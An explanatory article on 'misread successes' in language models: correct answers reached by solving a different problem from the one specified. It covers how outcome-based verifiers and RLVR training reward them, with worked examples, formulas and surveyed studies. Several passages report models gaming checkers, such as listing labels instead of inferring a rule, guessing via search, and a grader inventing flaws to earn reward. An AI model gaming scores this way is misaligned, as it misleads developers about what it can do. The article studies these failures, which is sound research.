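# Correct answers produced by misreading the task specification

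## What a misread success is and why a coarse score hides it

A misread success is an answer that earns full marks even though the model solved a different problem from the one in the question. The term applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, but the same thing happens in school. If a question asks for the area of a 4-by-4 square and a pupil works out the perimeter instead, the pupil still writes 16 and gets the mark, because the area is also 16. The marker cannot tell from the number which quantity the pupil worked out.

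AI developers test models on thousands of benchmark questions and train them on far more practice attempts. There are too many attempts for people to read the working, so a program usually marks them by comparing the final answer with a key. An attempt that misreads the question can therefore still be marked correct. When this happens, the benchmark overstates what the model can do, and training on marks given this way rewards the misreading along with everything else in the attempt.

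The task specification is the wording, stated conventions and examples that together fix the question. An outcome score is a mark that depends only on the final output, such as a matching number or a program that passes its tests, and the verifier is the program or model that assigns this score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it equals a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance by testing a program. Model-based verifiers are language models that act as judges. The reasoning trace is the working that most current models write out before or alongside the answer. An outcome score does not depend on the trace, and *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) describes such metrics as treating the reasoning process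 as a black box.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on outcome scores. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a recipe for training open language models, introduced it as a simplification of earlier practice. RLVR replaces the reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preferences, with a simple verification function. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. The verifier gives a fixed reward if the final answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The training algorithm then makes rewarded rollouts more likely. GRPO, a common choice, does this by comparing each rollout with the others in its group. The adjustment applies to the whole rollout, so whatever reading of the question the model started from gets the same credit as the arithmetic that followed.

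Whether a misread success is a verifier error depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi define a false positive as a reward for a response that fails the designer's intended standard, and they point out that picking the standard is already a choice. The pupil's 16 is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning about the problem as stated, but not if the designer wants only a correct final answer. Published false-positive rates therefore mean little unless the reader knows which standard the researchers applied.

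### What counts as a misreading

Misreading means working on a problem that differs from the specified one in a quantity, a condition, a definition or its scope. Mistaking a diameter for a radius changes a quantity. Overlooking the word "distinct" drops a condition. Starting the natural numbers at 0 when the task defines them as starting at 1 changes a definition. Stopping at one solution when the task requires all of them changes the scope.

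Several classifications of model errors include a category for misreading, under different names. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, separates "prompt misinterpretation", which covers misconstrued quantities, conditions and objectives, from errors of calculation, concept and logic. *Distributional Clarity* (2026) has a class called "Misunderstanding Question", which includes misread variables, function definitions and goals. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between conditions that the model ignored, introduced or misinterpreted, and reports all three among the frequent kinds of error. But error taxonomies designed to diagnose failures, like the one in *AMIR-GRPO*, are a poor guide to misread successes. The outcome score counts a misreading that happens to end in the right answer as a success, so a researcher who collects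 only wrong answers never sees it.

A misread success requires both a misreading and a reward. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear real example. The paper examines 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard problems. Physicists and, separately, a pair of language models looked for the first false step in the solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. One question described a violin using several parameters. It asked which group of parameters changes when a player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last member of that group goes up or down. The last member was a resonance frequency, f2, but the language model reasoned about an amplitude, a2, which was next to it in the list. It found that the amplitude falls and answered "down".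 The mute's added mass also lowers the frequency, so the answer was marked correct.

The part of the answer that concerned f2 had only two possible values, so an argument about the wrong symbol could easily reach the right one. In the same study, 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers contained an error, but only two had a real gap in the argument for the answer. The violin case was one of them. In the other 22, the error was in reasoning that the model dropped or repaired, in a side remark, or in a calculation that did not affect the requested answer. Yeadon and colleagues present the two as illustrations and make no claim about frequency.

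### Four look-alikes

Misreading the task is one of several flawed ways to reach a correct answer, and studies tend to count the others together with misreadings or in place of them. Each should be counted separately because a remedy for one may not help with another.

The most common kind is a bad argument for the right problem. The second of the two flaws that Yeadon and colleagues found is an example. The task was to count how many eigenvalues of a certain kind (numbers that a physical theory with extra dimensions produces) lie below 14. The model worked on that question throughout, but it wrongly inferred that every non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice and used an incorrect frequency to estimate their values. Two eigenvalues that it treated as identical are actually about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

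Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sort correct answers reached by faulty reasoning into six types, using the output of a small model trained on outcome rewards. One example is simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. None of the six types is a class of misreading, but "unverified assumptions" is close to one. In their example of this type, the task concerns the largest possible triangle, and the solver computes its area by assuming that it is equilateral, which turns out to be true. This is a misreading if the solver took "equilateral" to be part of the question, but a gap in the proof if the solver knew the triangle was arbitrary and guessed at the extreme case. To tell which happened, a grader has to look at how the assumption entered the trace, and often the trace doesn't contain enough evidence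 to decide.

A model may also remember the answer. Mang and colleagues use the term "Miracle Steps" for solutions that jump to the correct result after invalid or disconnected working. To see where the result might come from, they had the model answer without any working and kept its 64 likeliest candidates. These included the correct answer for 83 per cent of the problems with Miracle Steps, against 63 per cent of the problems with other kinds of false positive. They conclude that memorisation from pretraining is a likely contributor. The experiment doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion, since 64 candidates give the model many chances to be right. Requiring a longer or more exact answer makes it harder for a misreading to match the key, but doesn't hinder recall, because a remembered answer is as exact as the key.

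A model can also understand the task and deliberately game the score. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark that asked models to infer a logical rule from examples but checked only the labels the rule assigned. Models trained by RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of giving a rule, and one model did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) study a broader habit they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the correct answer by search, enumeration or guesswork instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. Sometimes the decision is explicit in the trace. One model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposed a candidate and checked it.

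Ren and colleagues also describe borderline cases, which they call problem substitution, where a solution silently drops a stated constraint and solves the simpler problem that remains. By the definition above this is a misreading, since the model works on a problem with a condition missing. The final answer doesn't show whether the model overlooked the condition or dropped it because the full problem was too hard. A trace in which the model states the constraint and later abandons it points to gaming, while one in which the constraint never appears is more consistent with an oversight. Ren and colleagues place these cases in a residual category with other shortcuts, so their headline rates for solution hacking cannot be used as rates of misreading.

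The last look-alike is a reasonable reading of an ambiguous task. A reading that the specification allows is not a misreading, even if the person who wrote the task meant another. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because its answer key assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, when one million is an equally standard choice. Whether a solution counts as a misreading can also depend on what the prompt includes. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on hundreds of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found that many of its technically valid solutions addressed a version he had not meant. The most common cause was a term with two accepted meanings, such as "convolution". The website that hosts the problems states which meaning applies, but nobody had given the agent those conventions,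 and if the prompt had included them, the same solutions would have been misreadings.

All of these distinctions rely on the reasoning trace as a record of what the model was working on, and that record is not always reliable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks, cutting the trace short left the model's predicted answers essentially unchanged. On such tasks, a misread condition in the trace may not have affected the answer, and a faultless trace is weak evidence that the model used the right reading.

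### A worked example

Suppose a project runs from Monday 3 March to Friday 14 March, and the task is to count the working days, excluding the first day. The two weeks contain 10 weekdays, so the correct answer is 9. A model that overlooks the exclusion gets 10.

Suppose the task asks, "Is it more than 8?" The correct reading gives 9 and the misreading gives 10, so both lead to "yes" and the verifier gives them the same mark. If the task asks for the number itself, the verifier accepts 9 and rejects 10. The yes/no version has a coarse score, meaning that many different problems or methods lead to the same mark.

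| Reading of the task | Count | "More than 8?" | "More than 9?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days, first day excluded (as specified) | 9 | yes | no |
| Working days, first day included | 10 | yes | yes |
| Calendar days, first day excluded | 11 | yes | yes |
| Working days, first and last days excluded | 8 | no | no |

"More than 8?" detects the solver who leaves out both ends but misses the other two misreadings, while "More than 9?" does the reverse. Either yes-or-no question detects a misreading only if the boundary between accepted and rejected answers falls between the specified reading and that misreading. A question-writer who hasn't thought of a particular misreading can only put the boundary there by accident. Asking for the number separates all four rows, and the question-writer doesn't need to foresee any of the misreadings.

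Sometimes even an exact check of the final number cannot reveal a misreading. If the start of the project is moved back to Saturday 1 March and everything else stays the same, the first day is no longer a working day, so excluding it removes nothing. The specified reading and the reading that ignores the exclusion then both give 10.

Multiple-choice questions fall between yes/no and open questions in how easily they hide a misreading, depending on the options. Suppose the correct answer is 9, but a solver misreads the question and gets 10. If the options are 5, 9, 14 and 20, the solver may well pick 9 because it is the nearest. If they are 8, 9, 10 and 11, the solver picks 10 and is marked wrong. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model whose RLVR data was all multiple-choice questions, names the format as a weakness because the model could reach the correct letter through illogical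 or factually wrong reasoning. This criticism applies to all flawed reasoning, including misreading. Some builders of training sets screen for coarse formats. *Big-Math* (2025), a collection of math problems for reinforcement learning, describes filters that identify multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions.

A verifier can be strict without being fine-grained. In formal mathematics, a program such as Lean checks every step of a proof. Yet, as Gupta and Joshi note, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which someone had to translate from the original problem. If the translation dropped a condition, a proof that passes every check still solves the wrong problem.

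### How large a share of the marks can be misread

How many of a model's rewarded answers are misread successes? Three quantities settle it. Let m be the share of attempts that misread the task. Let a be the probability that the verifier rewards a misread attempt, and c the probability that it rewards a faithful one, meaning an attempt at the problem as specified. Out of all attempts, a fraction ma is then both misread and rewarded, and a fraction (1 − m)c is both faithful and rewarded. The misread share of the rewarded answers is

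ma / (ma + (1 − m)c).

Of the three, a needs the most care because it combines luck and agreement. Luck is when a misread attempt reaches the correct answer by chance, through a slip or a guess. Agreement is the share of items on which the misread problem and the specified problem have the same answer, as they do for the project that starts on a Saturday. Luck shrinks quickly as the range of possible answers grows, but agreement may not, since it depends on how the two problems are related. If a condition rarely changes the answer, a model can ignore it with little effect on its score, however many digits the answer has.

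Three cases show how far the result can move. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

| Case | m | a | c | Misread and rewarded, per 1,000 attempts | Faithful and rewarded, per 1,000 attempts | Misread share of rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| Three-digit answer | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 810 | about 0.01% |
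| Very hard problem, easy misreading | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 60 | 7 | about 90% |

In the yes/no case, the model misreads one attempt in ten, and half of the misread attempts are marked correct anyway (a = 0.5). Roughly one rewarded answer in seventeen is then a misread success. A value of 0.5 for a is expected if the two readings agree on half of the items, and it may be too low. Suppose they agree on 80 per cent of the items, and the model solves its own misread problem correctly nine times in ten. Then 72 per cent of misread attempts are marked correct because the readings agree and the model makes no error. Another 2 per cent are marked correct because the readings differ and the model's error on the misread problem produces the right answer. That makes a equal to 0.74 and raises the share of rewarded answers that are misread successes to 8.4 per cent.

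The three-digit case changes only the form of the answer. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right with probability 0.001, and the misread share falls to about one rewarded answer in 8,000. This is the strongest argument for asking for numbers instead of verdicts, but it rests on the assumption that the two readings never lead to the same answer. If they do so on just 5 per cent of the items, and the model again solves the problem as it read it nine times in ten, a rises to about 0.045 and the share to nearly 0.6 per cent. That share is still small, but it is more than forty times what luck alone would give.

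On the very hard problem, by contrast, most correct answers come from misreadings. Faithful attempts succeed one time in a hundred. Three attempts in ten drop the difficult condition, which leaves an easy problem, and a fifth of those produce an answer that matches the key. Out of a thousand attempts, 67 match the key, and 60 of those solved the easier problem. A benchmark made of such items would report an accuracy of 6.7 per cent, of which faithful solutions account for 0.7 points. This can happen even without a coarse answer format. The answers could be three-digit numbers, so long as the easy and hard problems have the same answer on enough items.

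The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a rewarded answer is misread equal the odds that any attempt is misread, m/(1 − m), multiplied by a/c. Misreadings are therefore rarer among rewarded answers than among all attempts when a is smaller than c, and more common when a is larger. Difficulty affects the misread share mainly through c. With m at 0.1 and a at 0.05, a fall in c from 0.9 to 0.01 raises that share from 0.6 per cent to 36 per cent, although the model misreads no more often and the verifier is no easier to pass.

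Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, apply a model with the same structure to a wider class of faults. They divide attempts by whether the reasoning is sound, and write α for the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer and β for the chance that unsound reasoning does. They assume that α exceeds β, on the grounds that pretraining has given language models strong logical priors. Their split differs from the one between faithful and misread attempts, since a faithful attempt can still contain a bad argument. The corresponding assumption here would be that c exceeds a. This holds comfortably for the yes/no question and the three-digit answer, but fails for the very hard problem, where misread attempts are twenty times as likely to be rewarded as faithful ones.

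## Three views of how much misread successes matter

Researchers disagree about how often attempts that follow the specification are more likely to be marked correct than attempts that misread it, and about how much it matters when they aren't. Some hold that outcome scores are good enough in practice. Others think these scores reward the wrong skill, and others that the task itself is often at fault. Most of these researchers write about flawed reasoning in general, so their arguments need some restating to apply to misreadings.

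### Outcome scores are good enough

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a well-known reasoning model on this view. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the first version of the model earned reward only for a correct answer and for putting its working and answer inside the right tags. The team suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The team also chose not to use neural networks to grade answers or steps, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders in large training runs, and because retraining the graders takes computing power and complicates the process.

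GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, which is its reward minus its group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future. Wen and colleagues consider a large group in which a share p of the rollouts reason soundly, and sound and unsound reasoning reach the correct answer with probabilities α and β. They prove that the average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning. Whenever α exceeds β, training favours sound reasoning on average, although the verifier never checks the reasoning.

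The same algebra works for misreadings, with c in place of α, a in place of β and 1 − m in place of p. In the earlier yes/no example, if misread attempts are guesses and half of them are marked correct on each question, faithful attempts have an average advantage of about +0.12 and misread ones about −1.04. The signs reverse for the very hard problem with the easy misreading, where faithful attempts average −0.23 and misread ones +0.53. Wen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of this sort, noting that a bias from pretraining can lead to the right answer by coincidence and that training may then reinforce it.

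GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same question, which limits the theorem's protection. Suppose a equals 0.5 because the two readings give the same answer on half of the questions, and not because the model guesses. A misreading does not lower the reward on those questions, so GRPO corrects it only on the other half.

The theorem is also part of a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning or only makes existing solution paths more likely. Wen and colleagues report that when only correct answers with sound reasoning counted, their trained model kept its lead over the base model on the AIME, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. However, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, lists a finding that spurious rewards still improve Qwen2.5, the model family that Wen and colleagues used. A higher score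 is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the reward what its designer intended.

Two later studies, neither of which counted misreadings, are less encouraging. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that RLVR made the answer less dependent on the trace in 19 of 40 tasks. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that, in models that work with images, RLVR raised accuracy but not the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning.

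Another argument is that flawed successes may help a model start learning. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, so on a problem that the model cannot yet solve soundly, a flawed success may be the only thing to learn from. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call flawed successes "stepping stones", partly because they make up a larger share of the correct answers on problems that the model rarely solves. But the odds formula predicts a high flawed share whenever c is low, even if flawed successes don't help the model learn. The argument also applies better to skipped steps than to misreadings, because a model that drops a condition may get useful practice at algebra, but the reward gives it no incentive to put the condition back. Ding and colleagues favour penalising flawed successes, which they found hold training back later on.

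The practical case against checking the reasoning is stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a set of competition maths problems in which a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4 per cent false negatives, while a language-model verifier had 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives. Reasoning is also harder to label than answers. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, human annotators and language models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6 per cent of the solutions that both had labelled, but they agreed on whether the solution contained an error for only 79.3 per cent.

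### Outcome scores reward the wrong competence

DeepSeek's own researchers later made the opposing case in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), where they argued that correct answers do not guarantee correct reasoning. They report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept invalid proofs as sound. This weakness becomes visible when a task requires a proof, but not in competitions that require only a number.

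Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. For a model, performance is the score on a particular set of questions, and competence is the ability to solve the specified problem in general, including in cases the test left out. In the working-days example, if every project in the test starts on a weekend, a model that ignores the exclusion of the first day scores as well as one that applies it. Their answers differ only when a project starts on a working day. Similarly, in grid puzzles such as those of ConceptARC, a solver can produce the right grid from a rule that the puzzle's author did not intend.

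Performance can also understate competence. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a question that asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are numbers assigned to diagrams in particle physics. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals. It knew the physics but misread the question, and its answer of 35/384 was wrong because the task required the exact sum, 192.

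Shao and colleagues' remedy is to train a model to grade proofs and use its grades as the reward. They first rewarded the grader for matching experts' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, but saw that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. The grader had the same problem it was meant to fix, because its own reward depended on a coarse score. They then added a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The resulting system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is good evidence that models can check reasoning well enough to learn from it. The checking took a lot of computation, with each candidate going through 64 checks in the search for the hardest proofs.

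### The Policy Cliff argument

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) expresses the wrong-competence view mathematically. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the value of each possible next token is the highest total reward still obtainable after choosing it. An optimal policy always chooses a token with the highest value.

Xu first shows that values change smoothly with the reward. If the reward changes by at most ε everywhere, no value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The choice of token can still change abruptly. A strictly best token stays best after a small enough change in reward, but if two tokens tie for best, the slightest change can make either one the only best choice. To prove this, Xu adds ε to the value of one tied token and works backwards to a reward function that produces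 the new values. That function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. A policy that chose evenly among k tied tokens must then move (k − 1)/k of its probability (half, if two tokens tied) to the new best token, however small ε is.

Such ties arise when the reward is incomplete. Xu writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. If the training reward covers only the final answer, all traces that reach the right answer tie. At some points in a trace, several tokens may tie as best for the training reward, and one of them may do better on the missing part than the policy does on average. Xu proves that if the trained policy sometimes reaches such a point, it does strictly worse on the true reward than it could. He calls such a policy a "clever slacker" and gives the examples of ignoring formatting instructions and making up justifications after the answer. For misreadings,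 the missing part is credit for working on the specified problem.

This proves that an outcome score can leave a misreading uncorrected, but not how often this happens. The result is nearly obvious, since a policy that is not rewarded for careful reading need not read carefully. Any stronger conclusion depends on how well the assumptions fit real training.

Exact ties are the most doubtful assumption. A misreading ties with the faithful reading only on questions where both lead to the same answer. Xu treats every text separately, so an optimal policy could misread on those questions and read faithfully on the rest. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so a habit that loses reward on some may weaken on the others too. The discount causes a smaller problem. With γ below 1, later rewards are worth less, so a shorter trace beats a longer one with the same answer, and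 dropping a condition often shortens the trace. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no discount, so ties are more plausible there than in Xu's model.

DeepSeek's training is a rough real-world test. The first model's reward did not depend on the language of its reasoning, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language. This fits Xu's account, in which a small extra reward breaks a tie, except that performance fell slightly, so the two behaviours were probably not quite tied.

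Xu's theorems describe optimal policies, not the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path in an idealised setting. They show that the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two options, i and j, changes at the rate

p_i A_i − p_j A_j,

where p is an option's probability and A its advantage. If both options earn the same reward, their advantages are equal, and the likelier one pulls ahead. Sinha and colleagues apply this to final outputs, but the equation holds equally for a choice between readings. Suppose that at the start 30 per cent of attempts are faithful and rewarded, 20 per cent are misread and rewarded, and the rest fail. If the failures count as a single option, the ratio of faithful to misread attempts grows from 1.5 to about 2.7 by the time 95 per cent of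 attempts earn the mark. With the starting shares swapped, the misreading gains by the same amount.

Many training recipes also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that an optimization problem with such a penalty has a single best policy, which gives every option some probability, so no tie is left to break. In the standard solution, two equally rewarded readings keep the ratio they had in the reference model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for noisy rewards, where the penalty turns an all-or-nothing outcome into a stable mixture of good and bad behaviour. Xu accepts the point and describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker in favour of the base model's habits.

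In practice the penalty may do little to limit drift. DeepSeek set its coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, after which the penalty no longer counted earlier drift. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate on a single solution strategy, and that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent this. Their result about the penalty requires one strategy to earn clearly more than the next, so it does not cover exact ties.

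With these corrections, the argument supports a narrower claim than Xu's. When two readings earn the same score, training does not select against the misreading, and it tends to strengthen whichever reading was more common at the start. The size of the problem depends on how often the untrained model misreads, which the theory does not specify.

### The fault often lies in the task

People who have checked benchmark questions by hand often conclude that the questions are at fault. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. They set aside nine questions for a pilot and later dropped 11 of the other 90. Some of the 11 were ill-posed or contradicted themselves. Three were set in imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine an answer, and others had more than one defensible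 answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports an expert re-grading of leading physics benchmarks and concludes that broken evaluations had hidden how close models were to the maximum score.

If a question's text allows two interpretations, or omits a convention that its author took for granted, calling the model's interpretation a misreading assumes the point in dispute, that the text specifies only one problem. An auditor who compares the trace with the author's intention will report a misread success where a fair reader would see an ordinary success. Training on such questions rewards the model for guessing the author's habits, and the sensible repair is to rewrite the question. Feng and colleagues encountered such questions among the Erdős problems, where missing conventions led to valid answers to unintended questions.

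The argument has limits. The 16 in 99 figure counts wrong reference answers, so it doesn't measure how often questions are ambiguous. Some misreadings also contradict plain wording. The violin question was about a frequency, but the model reasoned about an amplitude. In the question about symmetry factors, all four attempts made the same substitution. Even with that agreement, a habit carried over from similar problems is a more likely cause than faulty wording, because physicists normally weight these diagrams by the reciprocals.

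### Where the views part

Four disagreements remain, and each can be tested.

1. **How common misread successes are in strong models.** Those who trust outcome scores expect few, because a stronger model solves more problems as specified. Their critics expect misread successes to persist wherever the questions fail to separate the readings. Counts of all flawed reasoning cannot settle this, since misreadings may be a small part of the total.

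2. **Whose error they are.** The same mismatch between trace and intention may be the model's fault or the question-writer's. To decide, someone has to read the specification without knowing the intended answer and ask whether it allows the model's reading.

3. **Whether training spreads them.** Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts decline where faithful attempts succeed more often, while the Policy Cliff argument predicts no correction where the readings tie. Both can be true of different questions in one training set, so the balance between those questions matters more than the average error rate.

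4. **Whether any method finds them reliably.** Critics of outcome scores need a check that works when the answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight language models the correct answer to help them find faulty reasoning. It helped when the solution's answer was wrong, but they found no evidence that it helped when the answer was right.

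## How often it happens in maths, science and multiple-choice questions

An early count comes from Minerva, a language model for maths and science that Google presented in 2022. Its developers read the model's solutions to 100 questions from MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, with 20 questions from each of five difficulty levels. On average, about 8 per cent of the correct answers came with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The share was below 5 per cent at the easiest level and 30 per cent at the hardest. The average is low because Minerva got more of the easy questions right, which gives them more weight. The figure for each level is rough, since it comes from at most 20 questions.

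The developers also looked at problems that Minerva almost never solved. They sampled 256 solutions to each problem and selected 270 problems on which exactly one solution had the correct answer. They read 25 of these correct-answer solutions and judged roughly 30 per cent to be false positives. The odds formula predicts a high share of false positives on problems this hard.

In one of the false positives, Minerva misread a question about how many integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. It treated 25³ as the first cube in the list and 250³ as the last, so it used the cubes of the listed numbers instead of the cubes among them. It then miscounted those cubes as four. The list happens to contain four cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so subtracting four from the 226 listed numbers gave the correct answer, 222.

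### Olympiad problems and small models

Later studies mostly found higher rates, though they set different standards. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcome rewards, on 146 competition problems that required a final answer. The problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad and OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of online forum problems. Maths graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning with access to the official solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

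The models answered 117 of the 146 problems correctly, but only 58 of those answers (49.6 per cent) had sound reasoning.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |

Among the OpenMathReasoning solutions that Guo and colleagues sampled, 42.3 per cent of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. They write that 57.7 per cent of the solutions had flaws, but their results table gives that figure as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, so they seem to have swapped the two.

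Under this standard a solution can fail without containing a false statement. One of the error types, "solution by guess", covers spotting a pattern in a few examples and asserting that it always holds. It was the main error in 34.1 per cent of the flawed solutions, a group that also includes failed proofs and wrong answers. Another 59.8 per cent were classed as "logical fallacies", a broad category. A model that gets the right formula for an IMO problem by trying small cases has not misread the problem, though it has not proved the formula. The zero out of 13 is therefore good evidence that these models could not prove their IMO answers, but it is little help in judging how well they read the questions.

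Reported rates are even higher for small models. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, collected 10,734 reasoning traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The tasks were school maths word problems (GSM8K), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC). Three language models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50 to 69 per cent of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. On individual tasks, the rate ranged from 44 per cent for Mistral on the word problems to 84 per cent for Qwen on HotpotQA.

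The three judges agreed fairly well with one another on a sample of 500 steps, but that doesn't show their judgments were correct. The cut-off also creates odd results. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a ten-step solution with two completely wrong steps averages 0.8 and passes. A misreading can also pass if the judges mark each later step on its own merits. A model that misreads the question in the first of five steps, then solves the wrong problem without error, would score 0.8, and its solution would count as sound.

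Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand into calculation errors, invented information, logical leaps and other errors. Without any special prompting, 60.3 per cent were calculation errors, a category that included using wrong numbers and misapplying facts. A misread quantity would probably be counted there, along with ordinary arithmetic slips.

Some percentages in this literature do not measure how often models go wrong. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, collected 159 solutions with correct answers, of which 83 (52 per cent) contained a wrong step, but they built the set to be balanced so that they could test automatic graders.

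### Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam

The most detailed labels come from the physics study in which Yeadon and colleagues tested how well language models can find errors in one another's reasoning. They started with 228 physics and physics-related questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They kept the 178 without images, then narrowed these to the 144 that required an exact answer instead of a choice between options, which made guessing harder. After they removed faulty questions and those that needed only factual recall, 79 remained. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question once, in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions.

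Each solution received two separate labels, one for whether the final answer was correct and one for the first step that contained an error. An error meant a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. Trying an approach and dropping it did not count as an error, but a false claim made along the way did. Unlike Guo and colleagues, the team did not count a plausible claim as an error just because it lacked a justification.

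Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced its own labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the whole exchange. The lead author combined the human and machine labels and settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed each label.

Finding the exact error was difficult even with this careful procedure. When both sides named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent expected by chance. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that had a correct answer and an error. GPT-5.5 also helped to label its own solutions. The labellers had the correct answers, which the team acknowledges could make subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss.

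In the final labels, 130 solutions had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer with an error somewhere in the reasoning. The 24 make up 15.6 per cent of the 154 correct answers, but most of their errors did no damage:

- In eight solutions, the error was in an abandoned line of thought, or the model repaired it before the end. One model claimed that a certain matrix had rank one, then calculated the rank correctly several steps later.
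- In seven, it was in a side remark. A model asked for the amplitude of a wave also misdescribed the wave's phase, which the question had not asked about.
- In seven, it was a slip in calculation that did not change the answer. In one of these, the same wrong factor entered both halves of a product and cancelled out.
- In two, the argument for the answer failed.

Of the last two cases, only the violin problem involves a misreading. In the eigenvalue problem, the model made false claims about the quantities in the question, but it was trying to count the right things. In the violin problem, it argued about the amplitude when the question unambiguously asked about the frequency. However, the model may have known that a mute lowers the frequency and written a poor justification in the trace, in which case the misreading did not produce the answer.

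The case shows that a leading model of 2026 can argue from a misreading of an expert-level question and still get full marks, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. One case in 154 solutions is 0.65 per cent. If the solutions were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.02 to 3.6 per cent, but the uncertainty is greater because the solutions come in threes, one from each model for the same question.

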